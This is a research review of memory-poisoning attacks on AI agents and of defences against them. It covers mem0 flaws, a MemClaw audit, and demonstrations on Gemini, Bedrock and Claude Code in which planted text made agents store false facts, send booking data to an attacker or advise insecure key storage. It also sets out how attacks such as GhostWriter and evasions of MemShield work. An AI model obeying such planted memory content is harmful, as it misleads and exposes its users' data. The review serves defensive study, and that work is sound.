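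Lin and colleagues describe ADAM, an extraction attack that uses earlier responses to estimate what else is in memory and adapts its questions accordingly. They count an attempt as successful if it recovers at least one new record, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the attacker has obtained most of the store.

### How much applies to mem0

These mechanisms apply to mem0 better than the measured rates do. The most direct experiment on a shared mem0 store is still ShadowMerge, the attack on mem0's former graph memory. All users in that experiment read from the same graph, so the high follow rate doesn't show whether mem0's scopes would have isolated them from one another.

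In mem0, the false policy in *The Misattribution Gap* would have to pass through extraction. A short version would probably survive, since mem0 stored nearly all the plain false statements in the MemPoison tests, but it might lose the citation that made it look official. All three agents would retrieve the policy only if their searches covered a common identifier. It would then be more likely to appear in their results than in the original experiment, because mem0 returns 20 results by default and the experiment returned three.

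To label external documents in mem0, a developer would have to attach the label to each entry and check it at retrieval. mem0's own fields don't identify the source document, and extraction creates new text from the original, much like the summaries that the label didn't cover in the study by Ahad and colleagues.

The contamination rates from EHRAgent shouldn't be applied to mem0, because much of the risk that remained after rewriting came from stored code. Mem0 stores short facts, which makes it more like the Slack test, although mem0 retrieves selected entries instead of loading the full history. If mem0 stored the microbiology convention as "Microbiology cultures count as lab tests", without mentioning the dashboard, the entry would mislead anyone who shared the store.

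The finding on pooled retrieval applies most directly to mem0. Mem0's filters can block the kind of disclosure found in MemLeak, provided the calling program sends the right identifier.

*Who Remembers What?* tested a private arrangement between one user and one agent. Mem0 is less well suited to this because no record in the hosted service carries both a user and an agent identifier. A developer could create a combined identifier such as "alice-travel" and let only that agent search the memories stored under it. The extraction step would still treat Alice's request for secrecy as an ordinary statement, so the program would have to recognise the request and choose the right identifier before sending the conversation to mem0.

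## What has been found in deployed products

In the experiments described so far, researchers ran the memory systems themselves and decided who could read each store. In a deployed product, the provider's code and default settings determine who can read each store, and these may contain mistakes. Evidence about these products comes from an audit of a live service, published security flaws, researchers' demonstrations, and companies' attempts to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants.

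### An audit of MemClaw

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of MemClaw, a live memory service for groups of agents. The five researchers who did the audit also built the service, and three of them work for Caura.ai, the company behind it.

MemClaw divides its users into tenants, which are usually separate customers. Each tenant can have several groups of agents, called fleets, and an entry may be visible to one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. An agent's credential also carries a trust level. At level 1 the agent can write to its own fleet, at level 2 it can also read other fleets' entries, and at level 3 it can write to other fleets.

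The team tested MemClaw with ArgusFleet, an open-source program that sends requests to the live service and checks the responses against the rules. ArgusFleet covers four dimensions of shared memory.

| Dimension | What ArgusFleet did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tried to read secrets outside an agent's scope | Found a missing check, since fixed |
| Provenance | Traced 50 chains of four linked entries back to their start | All 50 complete, with the right writers |
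| Propagation | Searched for 40 new facts from inside and outside the fleet that wrote them | Found in 117 of 120 searches inside and 0 of 80 outside |
| Time | Wrote 200 pairs of conflicting statements | The newer statement replaced the older in all 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both |

For the scope test, the team created four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself, and all 24 agents then tried to read all eight. In 164 of these 192 attempts, the agent had no right to the secret.

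In these attempts, ArgusFleet fetched every entry by identifier, which was not a violation because its key covers the whole tenant. To test the narrower rights, the team created keys for two agents in one fleet and used each key to request an entry that belonged to another. The agent at trust level 2 received the entry, as intended. The agent at level 1 also received it, although the request should have been refused.

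MemClaw correctly identified the calling agent, but the code that fetches an entry by identifier checked only whether the agent and the entry belonged to the same tenant. It did not check the fleet, the entry's scope or the trust level. Margalit and colleagues found this on 30 May 2026, and the service had a fix the next day. When they repeated the test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read another fleet's entries failed, and all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded.

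An agent needed to know the entry's identifier to exploit the flaw, but the provenance links in these tests contained the identifiers of earlier entries. An agent with access to a summary might have used those links to fetch the private entries the summary was drawn from.

Separately, 72 of the 164 searches for a forbidden secret returned it even though ArgusFleet had asked for results from one fleet only. Margalit and colleagues attribute this to how the filter works alongside similarity ranking, but a filter that removes other fleets' entries before ranking should exclude them however similar they are. They also don't explain why searches from other fleets found nothing in the propagation test. After the fix, they retested only fetching by identifier.

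The paper reports that tenants stayed separate. The code did compare tenants, but all the ArgusFleet tests ran inside one tenant, so none of them attempted access across tenants.

In the provenance test, ArgusFleet supplied the link to the previous entry with every write. The test therefore shows that MemClaw preserves such links, but not that working agents would record them.

New entries became visible almost immediately. In a separate test of eight facts, each appeared in the first search after it was written, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. An earlier version of the study had reported delays of tens of seconds, because ArgusFleet wrote all the facts before it began searching. Fast sharing helps agents work together, but a planted entry would reach them just as fast, and a safety check that runs after storage might be too late to stop it.

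The test of conflicting statements exposed a problem with corrections. MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 writes as near-duplicates before checking them for contradictions. Two statements that give different account numbers for Northgate Supplies are worded almost identically, so if the false number is already in the store, the service may reject the true one. If it accepts both, the newer statement replaces the older, which helps an attacker whose false number arrives second. ArgusFleet's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, so the share would probably differ in normal use.

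Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that an independent audit would be more convincing. They published unflattering results along with the test program and its records, so others can check most of the figures. But no one can reproduce the flaw on the live service any longer, so the evidence for it is their dated test and their reading of the code. The audit also did not measure a follow rate, because no language model read the entries and acted on them.

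### Published flaws in mem0

Security researchers publish software flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers so that different databases can refer to the same flaw. Most of the mem0 flaws published in 2026 involve missing identity checks.

Version 1.0.0 of mem0's self-hosted server let anyone add entries without logging in. It also let them overwrite existing entries, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31240* (2026). They could delete individual entries too, according to *CVE-2026-31244* (2026) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. GitHub (2026) lists no patched version for the flaw that let anyone add entries, although the current server checks credentials by default.

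The missing identity check in OpenMemory's API also let an attacker use its pause function to disrupt the service for everyone, according to *CVE-2026-59705 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The original CVE record, published on 7 July 2026, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Code change a3154d5 fixed it, and OSV's list of affected releases ends at version 2.0.4. IONIX, a security company, says OpenMemory is discontinued and will receive no further updates.

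INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59706* (2026) describes a related flaw in mem0's configuration API and links to the same code change. The flaw let anyone read the stored keys for services such as OpenAI in plain text, or make the server send requests to addresses inside the company's network.

Mem0's code for FAISS, one of the databases it supports, had a flaw with a different cause. It loaded files with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when a program opens them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7597* (2026) lists versions up to 1.0.11 as affected, and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mem0ai package* (2026) gives 2.0.0b2, a test release, as the first fixed version.

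Anyone who could reach a server over the network had the kind of direct access that AgentPoison assumes if that server let strangers overwrite entries. The advisories don't estimate how many such servers there were. In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, classified the OpenMemory flaw as having a proof of concept but no known active attacks. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7597* found no reports of anyone exploiting the FAISS flaw by 30 October 2026, but warns that a lack of reports is not evidence of safety.

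### Demonstrations on Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code

Security researcher Johann Rehberger and teams at Palo Alto Networks and Cisco have shown how outside content can change the memory of commercial agents.

| Product | What persisted | How far it reached | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | False personal details | Later conversations with the same user | No fix reported |
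| An agent built on Amazon Bedrock | An instruction to send data to the attacker | Later sessions with the same user | Nothing; Amazon recommended existing protections |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Hostile instructions in memory files and settings | All of the user's projects and sessions, even after a restart | Removed user memories from the system prompt |

Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it processes untrusted content. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a way around this restriction. Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. The instructions made Gemini end the summary by offering more information, and told it to save certain details to memory if the user replied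 "yes", "sure" or "no".

When Rehberger replied, Gemini acted as if he had asked it to save the details, and stored that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. MPBench later tested this kind of attack, conditional command insertion, on other agents. Rehberger's single demonstration doesn't show how often Gemini would store such details.

Google considered both the likelihood and the impact low. When Gemini saves a memory, it shows a notice with a link to the stored information, so an attentive user could catch the change. Techzine reports that Google had responded to earlier attacks by restricting the links that could carry data out of Gemini, but had not fixed delayed tool invocation.

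The attack on Amazon Bedrock targeted the step that writes memory. When a developer turns memory on, a Bedrock agent summarises each session and adds the summary to its system instructions in later sessions. For *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 built a travel assistant and had a user ask it to read a web page about national parks.

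Invisible text on that page included a fake marker for the end of the conversation, followed by the attacker's instructions and an invented conversation that repeated them. Because of the fake marker, the summarising model treated the attacker's text as part of its own instructions and wrote it into the summary.

The assistant's reply looked normal because the hostile text was aimed at the summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking but also sent the details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address and opening it.

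In the MemPoison tests, the attack text had to get through a memory writer that was working normally. Unit 42 instead took control of the summarising model that writes Bedrock's memory. Bedrock's default prompt made this easier because it gave the model the full text of the web page and told it to keep every detail. An application that sends tool results to mem0 could expose mem0's extraction model to the same kind of attack.

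Unit 42 left Bedrock's Guardrails, which filter hostile prompts, turned off. Amazon says Guardrails provide effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that the attack doesn't reveal a flaw in the platform. But Unit 42 gives no results with Guardrails on, so the demonstration applies to a minimally protected agent. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that protect against such attacks.

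Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes in files on the user's computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. Cisco's attack, MemoryTrap, begins when a user asks the agent to set up an untrusted code repository. Claude offers to install the software packages the code needs, and the user agrees.

During installation, one package runs a script that overwrites the memory files of every project and changes a setting so that hostile text enters the agent's context before each prompt. If the user has turned automatic memory off, the script turns it back on whenever Claude Code starts. When Cisco's researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret API key, it recommended a source file in the project, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

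Version 2.1.50 took user memories out of the system prompt, so text in the memory files no longer has the same authority over the model. A script can still change the files, and Cisco reports no change to the setting that adds text before each prompt. An OWASP article calls the update the right fix for this route, but its author took part in Cisco's research.

Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user, including any script running under the user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is partly justified, since an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal files or change code. But changing the memory also gives the attacker a less obvious way to influence the developer's work after the script has finished.

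In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warns that a poisoned memory could spread to other users and subagents, but Cisco's demonstration didn't test this. Rehberger attacked only his own account, and Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory to contain the damage. These demonstrations show that planted content can outlast a session in commercial products, but the evidence that it can spread between users still comes from experiments such as ShadowMerge.

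### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to influence what assistants recommend, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning.

Some companies' web pages have a button that opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source on health or finance. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

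Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained full marketing copy, with a list of product features for the assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including the CiteMET software package, that let website owners add these buttons easily.

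The prompts would be hard to catch by tracking provenance, because when the user clicks the button, the assistant receives the text as the user's own message. A system that assigns more trust to users than to web pages would give the company's claim the user's level of trust.

Microsoft's report counts attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own Copilot.

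The method could also miss cases. A button on a website would not appear in the data unless someone emailed its link. Microsoft recommends that security teams search for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". If its own researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts that avoid these words, which would explain why every prompt they found contained such wording.

Microsoft concluded in February 2026 that the practice was already widespread. In November, the IT Pro article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quoted a more cautious view from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia. He said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most known cases came from researchers.

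The two views are compatible because Microsoft found businesses that wanted more recommendations, while Kasabji was talking about attackers. A business needs only a free tool and a button to plant an advertisement, and it can benefit even if most attempts fail. A criminal who wants to redirect a payment may find it easier to steal a password, because the memory attack requires an agent that can make payments, a planted entry that fits a later invoice, and a victim who doesn't check the account number.

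Kasabji's view also rests only on attacks that somebody noticed. Marketing prompts are relatively easy to find because many people receive the same link and the instruction is visible in its address. But a false account number for Northgate Supplies might appear on only one web page and enter one company's memory as an ordinary fact. If the company later loses money, its investigators may blame a fraudulent invoice or a mistake by the model, especially if the entry doesn't record its source.

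None of these sources shows how often memory poisoning succeeds. A success rate requires the number of attempts, including failed ones, and the number in which the planted entry changed what an agent did. Microsoft has a partial count of attempts but no count of successes. Rehberger, Unit 42 and Cisco each showed an attack that worked but don't report how many attempts failed first.

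## Defences and what tests of them show

A developer could stop a false account number for Northgate Supplies at four points. A filter can reject the supplier's notice before it becomes an entry. The memory store can record where the entry came from and how long it should last. A check at retrieval can keep the entry out of the payment agent's context, and a check before payment can block the transfer. These defences also act on genuine entries, which are probably far more common than planted ones, so a useful test measures how a defence affects ordinary work as well as how many attacks it stops.

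### Filters before writing

Memory poisoning often starts the same way as prompt injection, with hostile text in something the agent reads, so detectors for prompt injection might catch it too. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on attacks from MPBench. PIGuard, DataFilter and CommandSans use smaller models trained for the task, while PromptArmor prompts a general model with 70 billion parameters to look for injected instructions. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

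| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
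| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best, but it caught only half as many attacks that lacked recognisable wording as attacks that had it. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged attacks.

Retraining the detectors had mixed results, although Dash and colleagues conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. PromptArmor got slightly worse. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold. CommandSans's false alarm rate fell from 45% to under 9%. Even after retraining, no detector caught half of the weak-signal attacks.

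Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one write in 1,000 is hostile. With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and hostile share h, the share of alarms that are real is

d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

PromptArmor's original rates give

0.6767 × 0.001 / (0.6767 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.063

In 100,000 writes, the detector would catch 68 of the 100 hostile ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about 6% of the alarms would be real. A reviewer would have to check about 16 alarms to find one attack. Software that discarded flagged text would lose about 15 harmless writes for every hostile one it stopped. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.07%.

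The rate of one hostile write in 1,000 is an assumption, because the evidence from deployed products doesn't show how common such writes are. PromptArmor's 1% false alarm rate is also uncertain. The published detection rates are consistent with a sample of 300 attacks, and if the harmless sample was the same size, PromptArmor raised only three false alarms. The true false alarm rate could then be nearly 3%, in which case only about 2% of alarms would be real.

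A developer can also instruct the agent to refuse suspicious requests to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues improved such instructions with GEPA, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt. With the improved instructions, the storage rate on one group of attacks was 6.2% for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% for DeepSeek-v4. An adapted attack raised these rates to 64.6% and 21.8%.

The same team had more success with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random poisoned document higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a developer would choose, and a developer who uses a model through an API usually can't see its activations.

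### What filtering costs on mem0

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences on mem0 version 2.0.15, using conversations without attacks. The tests used half of LOCOMO, which was five conversations cut to 150 turns each, and 255 questions that could still be answered from the shortened conversations. Bhowmik ran each defence three times.

Two of the defences inspect the text of each message before mem0 extracts anything from it. One looks for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", but never found a match. The other asks a language model whether the message is suspicious. This check blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (the same three in every run) and added 1.5% to the agent's token use.

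Neither defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of one or two points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the language model filter. Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking one message changes what mem0 extracts from later ones. Accuracy on a single conversation moved by as much as nine points even with a defence that blocked nothing.

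These small side effects were measured in friendly conversations between two people, who rarely write anything that resembles an attack. An office inbox contains many genuine instructions from colleagues and suppliers, so a filter would probably raise more false alarms there.

### Entries that do harm together or later

A filter that examines one entry at a time may pass text that becomes harmful only in combination. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with a benchmark called *MemPoison*, the same name that Wang and colleagues gave their attack on mem0. It has 1,227 cases at three levels:

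- *Single entry.* The attacker states that a company's software has moved to a new address, which the attacker controls.
- *Several entries.* The attacker mentions on separate occasions that there are two environments for running the software, that the new one is faster, and what its address is.
- *Delayed.* The attacker plants an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address. It has no effect until somebody asks for that report.

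The team tested ten models with three simple types of memory, one of which stored extracted facts. The table shows how often the models followed planted content when answering each case's later request, and how accurate they were when nothing had been planted.

| Defence | Single entry | Several entries | Delayed | All attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |
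| Consistency check before writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
| Language model judge before writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 93.81% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 58.64% | 61.28% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% | 93.77% |

The combined defence, which checks memory before writing and at retrieval, reduced the follow rate most at every level. Gao and colleagues also tested the two defences that Sunil and colleagues had built for health records. With these defences, the overall follow rates were 30.82% and 27.27%.

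Gao and colleagues argue that filters that check entries before they are saved to memory inherently miss some attacks, because the harm isn't visible yet. Attacks split across several entries support this. Each entry looked plausible on its own, but when all of them reached the model together, they caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases.

The argument is less convincing for delayed attacks. The language model judge cut the follow rate for these attacks by about 75%, roughly the same proportion as for single entries. The instruction in the example above already contains an outside address and a command to send a financial report there, so a filter has something to detect.

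To measure whether two retrieved entries act together, Gao and colleagues remove each one, then both, and record how much the agent's response changes. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes from removing one entry and Δᵢⱼ is the change from removing both, then

interaction = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

If the harm needs both entries, removing either one prevents it. With harm scored from 0 to 1, the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are two copies of the same false claim, removing one changes nothing but removing both prevents the harm, so the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A negative value can therefore reveal duplicates that counterfactual composition testing, which removes one entry at a time, could miss.

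### Labels, expiry dates and rollback

Some defences let an entry into the store but label it. A provenance label might record that an account number came from Northgate's website. A trust label adds a judgement about that source. Software can use that judgement to allow the entry in a summary but not in a payment.

The strictest rule is to store only what the user says. Bhowmik included such a check among the four defences, but LOCOMO doesn't record where messages came from, and the software treated them all as the user's. The check was therefore never triggered, so the absence of any measured drawback is not evidence about the rule. A research agent following this rule would remember nothing from suppliers' websites, which the company had asked it to read.

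Labels on memory entries can also improve performance on ordinary tasks. *MemGuard* (2026) has a verifier check the agent's attempts at tasks and stores the result with each entry, along with usage statistics and links to conflicting entries. It uses these to rank, merge or archive entries. Across four benchmarks of terminal, programming and web tasks, it beat the strongest competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 points on WebArena. These gains don't measure security, since a harmful procedure can still complete its task.

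An expiry date limits how long an entry can do harm. If entries from websites expired after a week, the false account number would be gone before Northgate's invoice arrived three weeks later. But the research agent's legitimate notes on prices would be gone too, and an attacker could renew the false entry by leaving the notice on the website for the agent to read again.

Rollback restores the memory store to an earlier state. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a vendor's comparison of two products, lists snapshots and rollback among the features of OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, along with quarantine and cryptographic hashes. The hashes show whether somebody has changed an entry since the system recorded it, but they don't help if the entry was false from the start. Rolling back to a snapshot taken before the false entry removes it, but also removes every legitimate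 entry written after that snapshot. The comparison gives no test results.

The safeguards Mem0 claims for its software are mainly the features already described: scope filters, access keys, attribution fields, expiry dates and a history of changes. The flaws published in 2026 are the most direct independent evidence about the access controls. The other safeguards help an administrator separate, trace or remove entries, but none checks whether an entry is true. Studies that used mem0 to test defences added their own checks, so they don't show how much mem0's built-in fields would help during an attack.

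### Comparing entries at retrieval

A check at retrieval can take into account the user's request and the other entries that the search returned, but it has to run again for each request. *MEMSAD* checks each entry once, before it is written, and puts the time this takes at about two milliseconds per entry. It contrasts this with checks that run repeatedly and take longer as more entries are retrieved.

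Judging retrieved entries one at a time makes little use of the extra information. Bhowmik's fourth defence, a reranker, has a language model judge separately whether to trust each of the ten retrieved entries, without seeing the question or the original message. The reranker removed only 2.2% of entries, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one entry. Mem0 returns 20 entries by default, so the share of questions affected might be higher in normal use.

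In a sample of 50 removals by the reranker, the entry's content justified only two. Another 26 removed an entry relevant to the question, and in three of these the agent gave a wrong answer where it had been right without the defence. Overall accuracy didn't change detectably, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed how often the reranker withheld honest entries. The reranker increased token use by 3.0%, and all four defences together increased it by 4.5%.

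An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of this loss came from using a different model to answer the questions. Other tests of defences could contain the same error if they run the protected and unprotected agents on different models.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning that related memory entries lead to. It treats an entry as suspect if the resulting reasoning departs from the consensus, and it stores detected errors in a second memory as lessons. In the hospital example, most stored cases would show the agent looking up a patient under that patient's own number, so a planted case that redirects the agent to someone else's number would stand out.

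*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. These figures should be read with caution because the survey names the wrong authors for A-MemGuard and describes a check before writing to memory, whereas *MEMSAD* describes one after retrieval.

Consensus also fails if the attacker can write most of the related entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries but fails against FARMA, which floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other. The paper proposes a different defence, SENTINEL, which combines provenance labels with a check for entries that imitate the agent's own reasoning. Another problem, raised by Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) in *When Agents Remember Too Much*,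 is that stores of plain facts contain no reasoning paths to compare. Mem0 mainly stores such facts.

### MemShield and coordinated entries

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use agreement between entries as a warning sign instead. Their defence looks for evidence that one attacker planted several of the retrieved entries. Its first tier ignores the text and calculates three scores from the metadata of the k retrieved entries:

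burst = pairs of entries written close together in time / all pairs

writer overlap = 1 − (different writers / k)

context overlap = largest number of entries from one context / k

In one example, an agent retrieves four entries when asked whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in one session, and all three give the wrong answer. MemShield combines scores of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75 into a value of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so it flags the group without calling a language model.

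Groups below the threshold go to the second tier, where a language model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious. MemShield takes the highest of these and compares it with a limit set from N clean groups. If future clean groups resemble those used to set the limit, then

P(false alarm from the judge) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 8.2%. The third tier accepts any group that the first two haven't flagged.

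The team tested all 48 combinations of four models, three embedding models and four datasets. The language model judge alone caught an average of 38% of the attacks, and MemShield caught 99%. But the metadata scores alone also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection. MemShield made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that sent every entry to the judge.

False alarms averaged 9.6%, or about one honest request in ten. The paper's abstract describes this as within the 8.2% bound, but that bound covers only the judge. The first tier's threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so it flags about 5% of clean groups before the judge sees them.

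That rate could be much higher on mem0. Suppose Alice tells the assistant four things about a supplier in one conversation, and a later search returns all four. They have the same writer and session, and she said them within minutes of each other. The scores would be 1, 0.75 and 1, higher than those of the attack in the example. MemShield would flag this ordinary conversation unless the developer recalibrated it for a store in which one exchange often produces several entries.

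Deshmukh and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker changed writer names, to 87% when they spread the entries out in time, and to 47% when they evaded all three scores. Detection rose with the number of planted entries in the results, from 73% with two to 93% with three and 100% with four or more. A single planted entry, such as one false account number, is outside the defence's scope.

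### GhostWriter and a defence in two stages

Torres and colleagues tested both an attack and a defence on current agents, including mem0. In their attack, GhostWriter, an outsider who can't talk to the agent or open its memory sends an email or a calendar invitation. In one email, the attacker writes that a new colleague named Mallory now handles records and asks the user to include her when sending proposals. If the agent saves this, it may later copy Mallory into confidential messages.

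To improve retrieval, the attacker sorts a public collection of emails by topic and chooses the topic T closest to the user's expected request. The attacker then rewrites the planted text p until its average similarity to the emails qᵢ in that topic is high enough:

score(p) = (1/|T|) Σᵢ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ))

The attacker's embedding model E was different from the agents' model, so the attack didn't depend on knowing which one they used.

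The team adapted five memory systems (A-Mem, mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL) to act as office assistants. ExpeL stores past attempts at tasks as examples. Each system first processed 32 emails and calendar events from an invented working week. The team then tried 16 attack scenarios five times with each of four models.

The average storage rate was about 98%. Mem0 and ExpeL stored somewhat less than the others because they rewrite what they receive. These two also tended to have lower retrieval rates, down to 57% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the agents followed the planted entry about 60% of the time. The store was small and the later request matched the attacker's target, so this rate would probably be lower across a month of varied office work.

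Prompt injection detectors gave little protection. DataFilter caught none of the attacks. PromptArmor, here running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that described a change politely, like the one about Mallory. This gap is wider than in MPBench.

Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which checks entries before writing and can screen them again at retrieval. The first of its three saving policies simply asks a language model whether an entry will be useful. The second has the model score the entry's usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o from 0 to 1, and then calculates

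U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The policy admits an entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. Instructions have type 1.0 and facts have type 0. An order from an untrusted email, with origin 0.2, scores V = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. But a fact scores V = 0 whatever its source. The false account number for Northgate would pass even with reliability 0, because an entry rated essential still has U = 0.6.

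Under the third policy, a language model scores each entry on a checklist of seven items, and any entry that scores poorly on potential for harm is rejected. The policy then combines the other scores, giving extra weight to sensitivity and source. A second language model reviews the scores and the source information for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first model. This policy might stop the false account number, but it could also reject a genuine change of account for the same reason.

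The table shows results for the polite emails, which were harder to detect.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| A-MAC, an existing filter for usefulness | 84% stored on average |
| First policy | About 80% stored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, and nearly all with Gemini |
| Second policy | 70% to 84% stored with Gemini |
| Third policy | 15% stored on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 77% with Llama |
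| Third policy and retrieval screen | Less than 12% followed with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 20% with Llama |

The retrieval screen rejects entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions from untrusted sources, include outside claims that can't be verified, or contradict trusted information. It made up for much of Llama's difficulty with the checklist.

To measure usefulness, the team asked the agents about the working week and gave them tasks, some of which depended on details that had changed. On A-Mem, the retrieval screen and the third policy each lowered the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, and the agents still usually chose the right tool. Results for mem0 and the other systems were broadly similar, except that Llama was less consistent and ExpeL did worse as the policies became stricter.

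This is a good trade-off if it lasts, but Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew the checklist could revise the email until it passed, as the adapted attack on prompt hardening suggests.

### Checks before an action

A final check can ignore the agent's answers and examine only what it is about to do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, give the agent a second memory that holds only information relevant to safety. After each step s, a memory manager M updates this shadow memory m, and a judge J uses it to approve or reject the next action a:

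mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

(decision, reason) = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Rereading the full record before every action would make the total work grow with the square of the number of steps. With a short shadow memory, the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

ShadowMem's manager and judge share one small model, Qwen3-4B, trained to detect attacks without blocking normal work. In one test, a malicious user combined tool calls that looked harmless individually. ShadowMem cut the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 8.3%. The agent completed 94.4% of ordinary tasks and used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. In another test, ShadowMem stopped all repeated prompt injections, and the agent completed 73.0% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without the defence.

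Wang, Jiang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the threats they study, so these figures don't apply to planted entries. ShadowMem tracks events during an interaction, but in the Northgate example the hostile notice arrived three weeks earlier, in another agent's session. The payment agent's shadow memory might therefore contain only a genuine invoice and a plausible account number. The shadow memory is also a model-written summary, and the paper acknowledges that the agent's behaviour can influence it indirectly.

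Louck uses a fixed rule instead of a judge. Each entry's authority depends on its origin, and rewriting the entry can't raise it. Before a consequential action, a gate checks whether the entries it is based on have enough authority. Louck compared this with other kinds of defence on eight models, using a direct attack and three ways of disguising an entry's origin.

In the test, the gate stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content. Tracking what each entry was derived from lowered this to 47%, but summaries and trusted tools that repeated hostile text could still hide the source. The gate took 1.3 microseconds per decision, while a language model judge took about two seconds.

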